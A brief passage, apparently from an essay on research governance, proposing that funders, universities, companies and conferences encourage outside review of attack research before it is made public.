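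A funder could require early review from the researchers it funds, but not from hobbyists or company researchers. Universities and companies could cover most of the others by requiring their staff to get a second opinion before posting an attack. They would have to find reviewers who understand the work and do not benefit from its publicity. In the meantime, conferences could ask authors to state whether anyone outside the team read the paper before they first made it public, and what changes that person advised.
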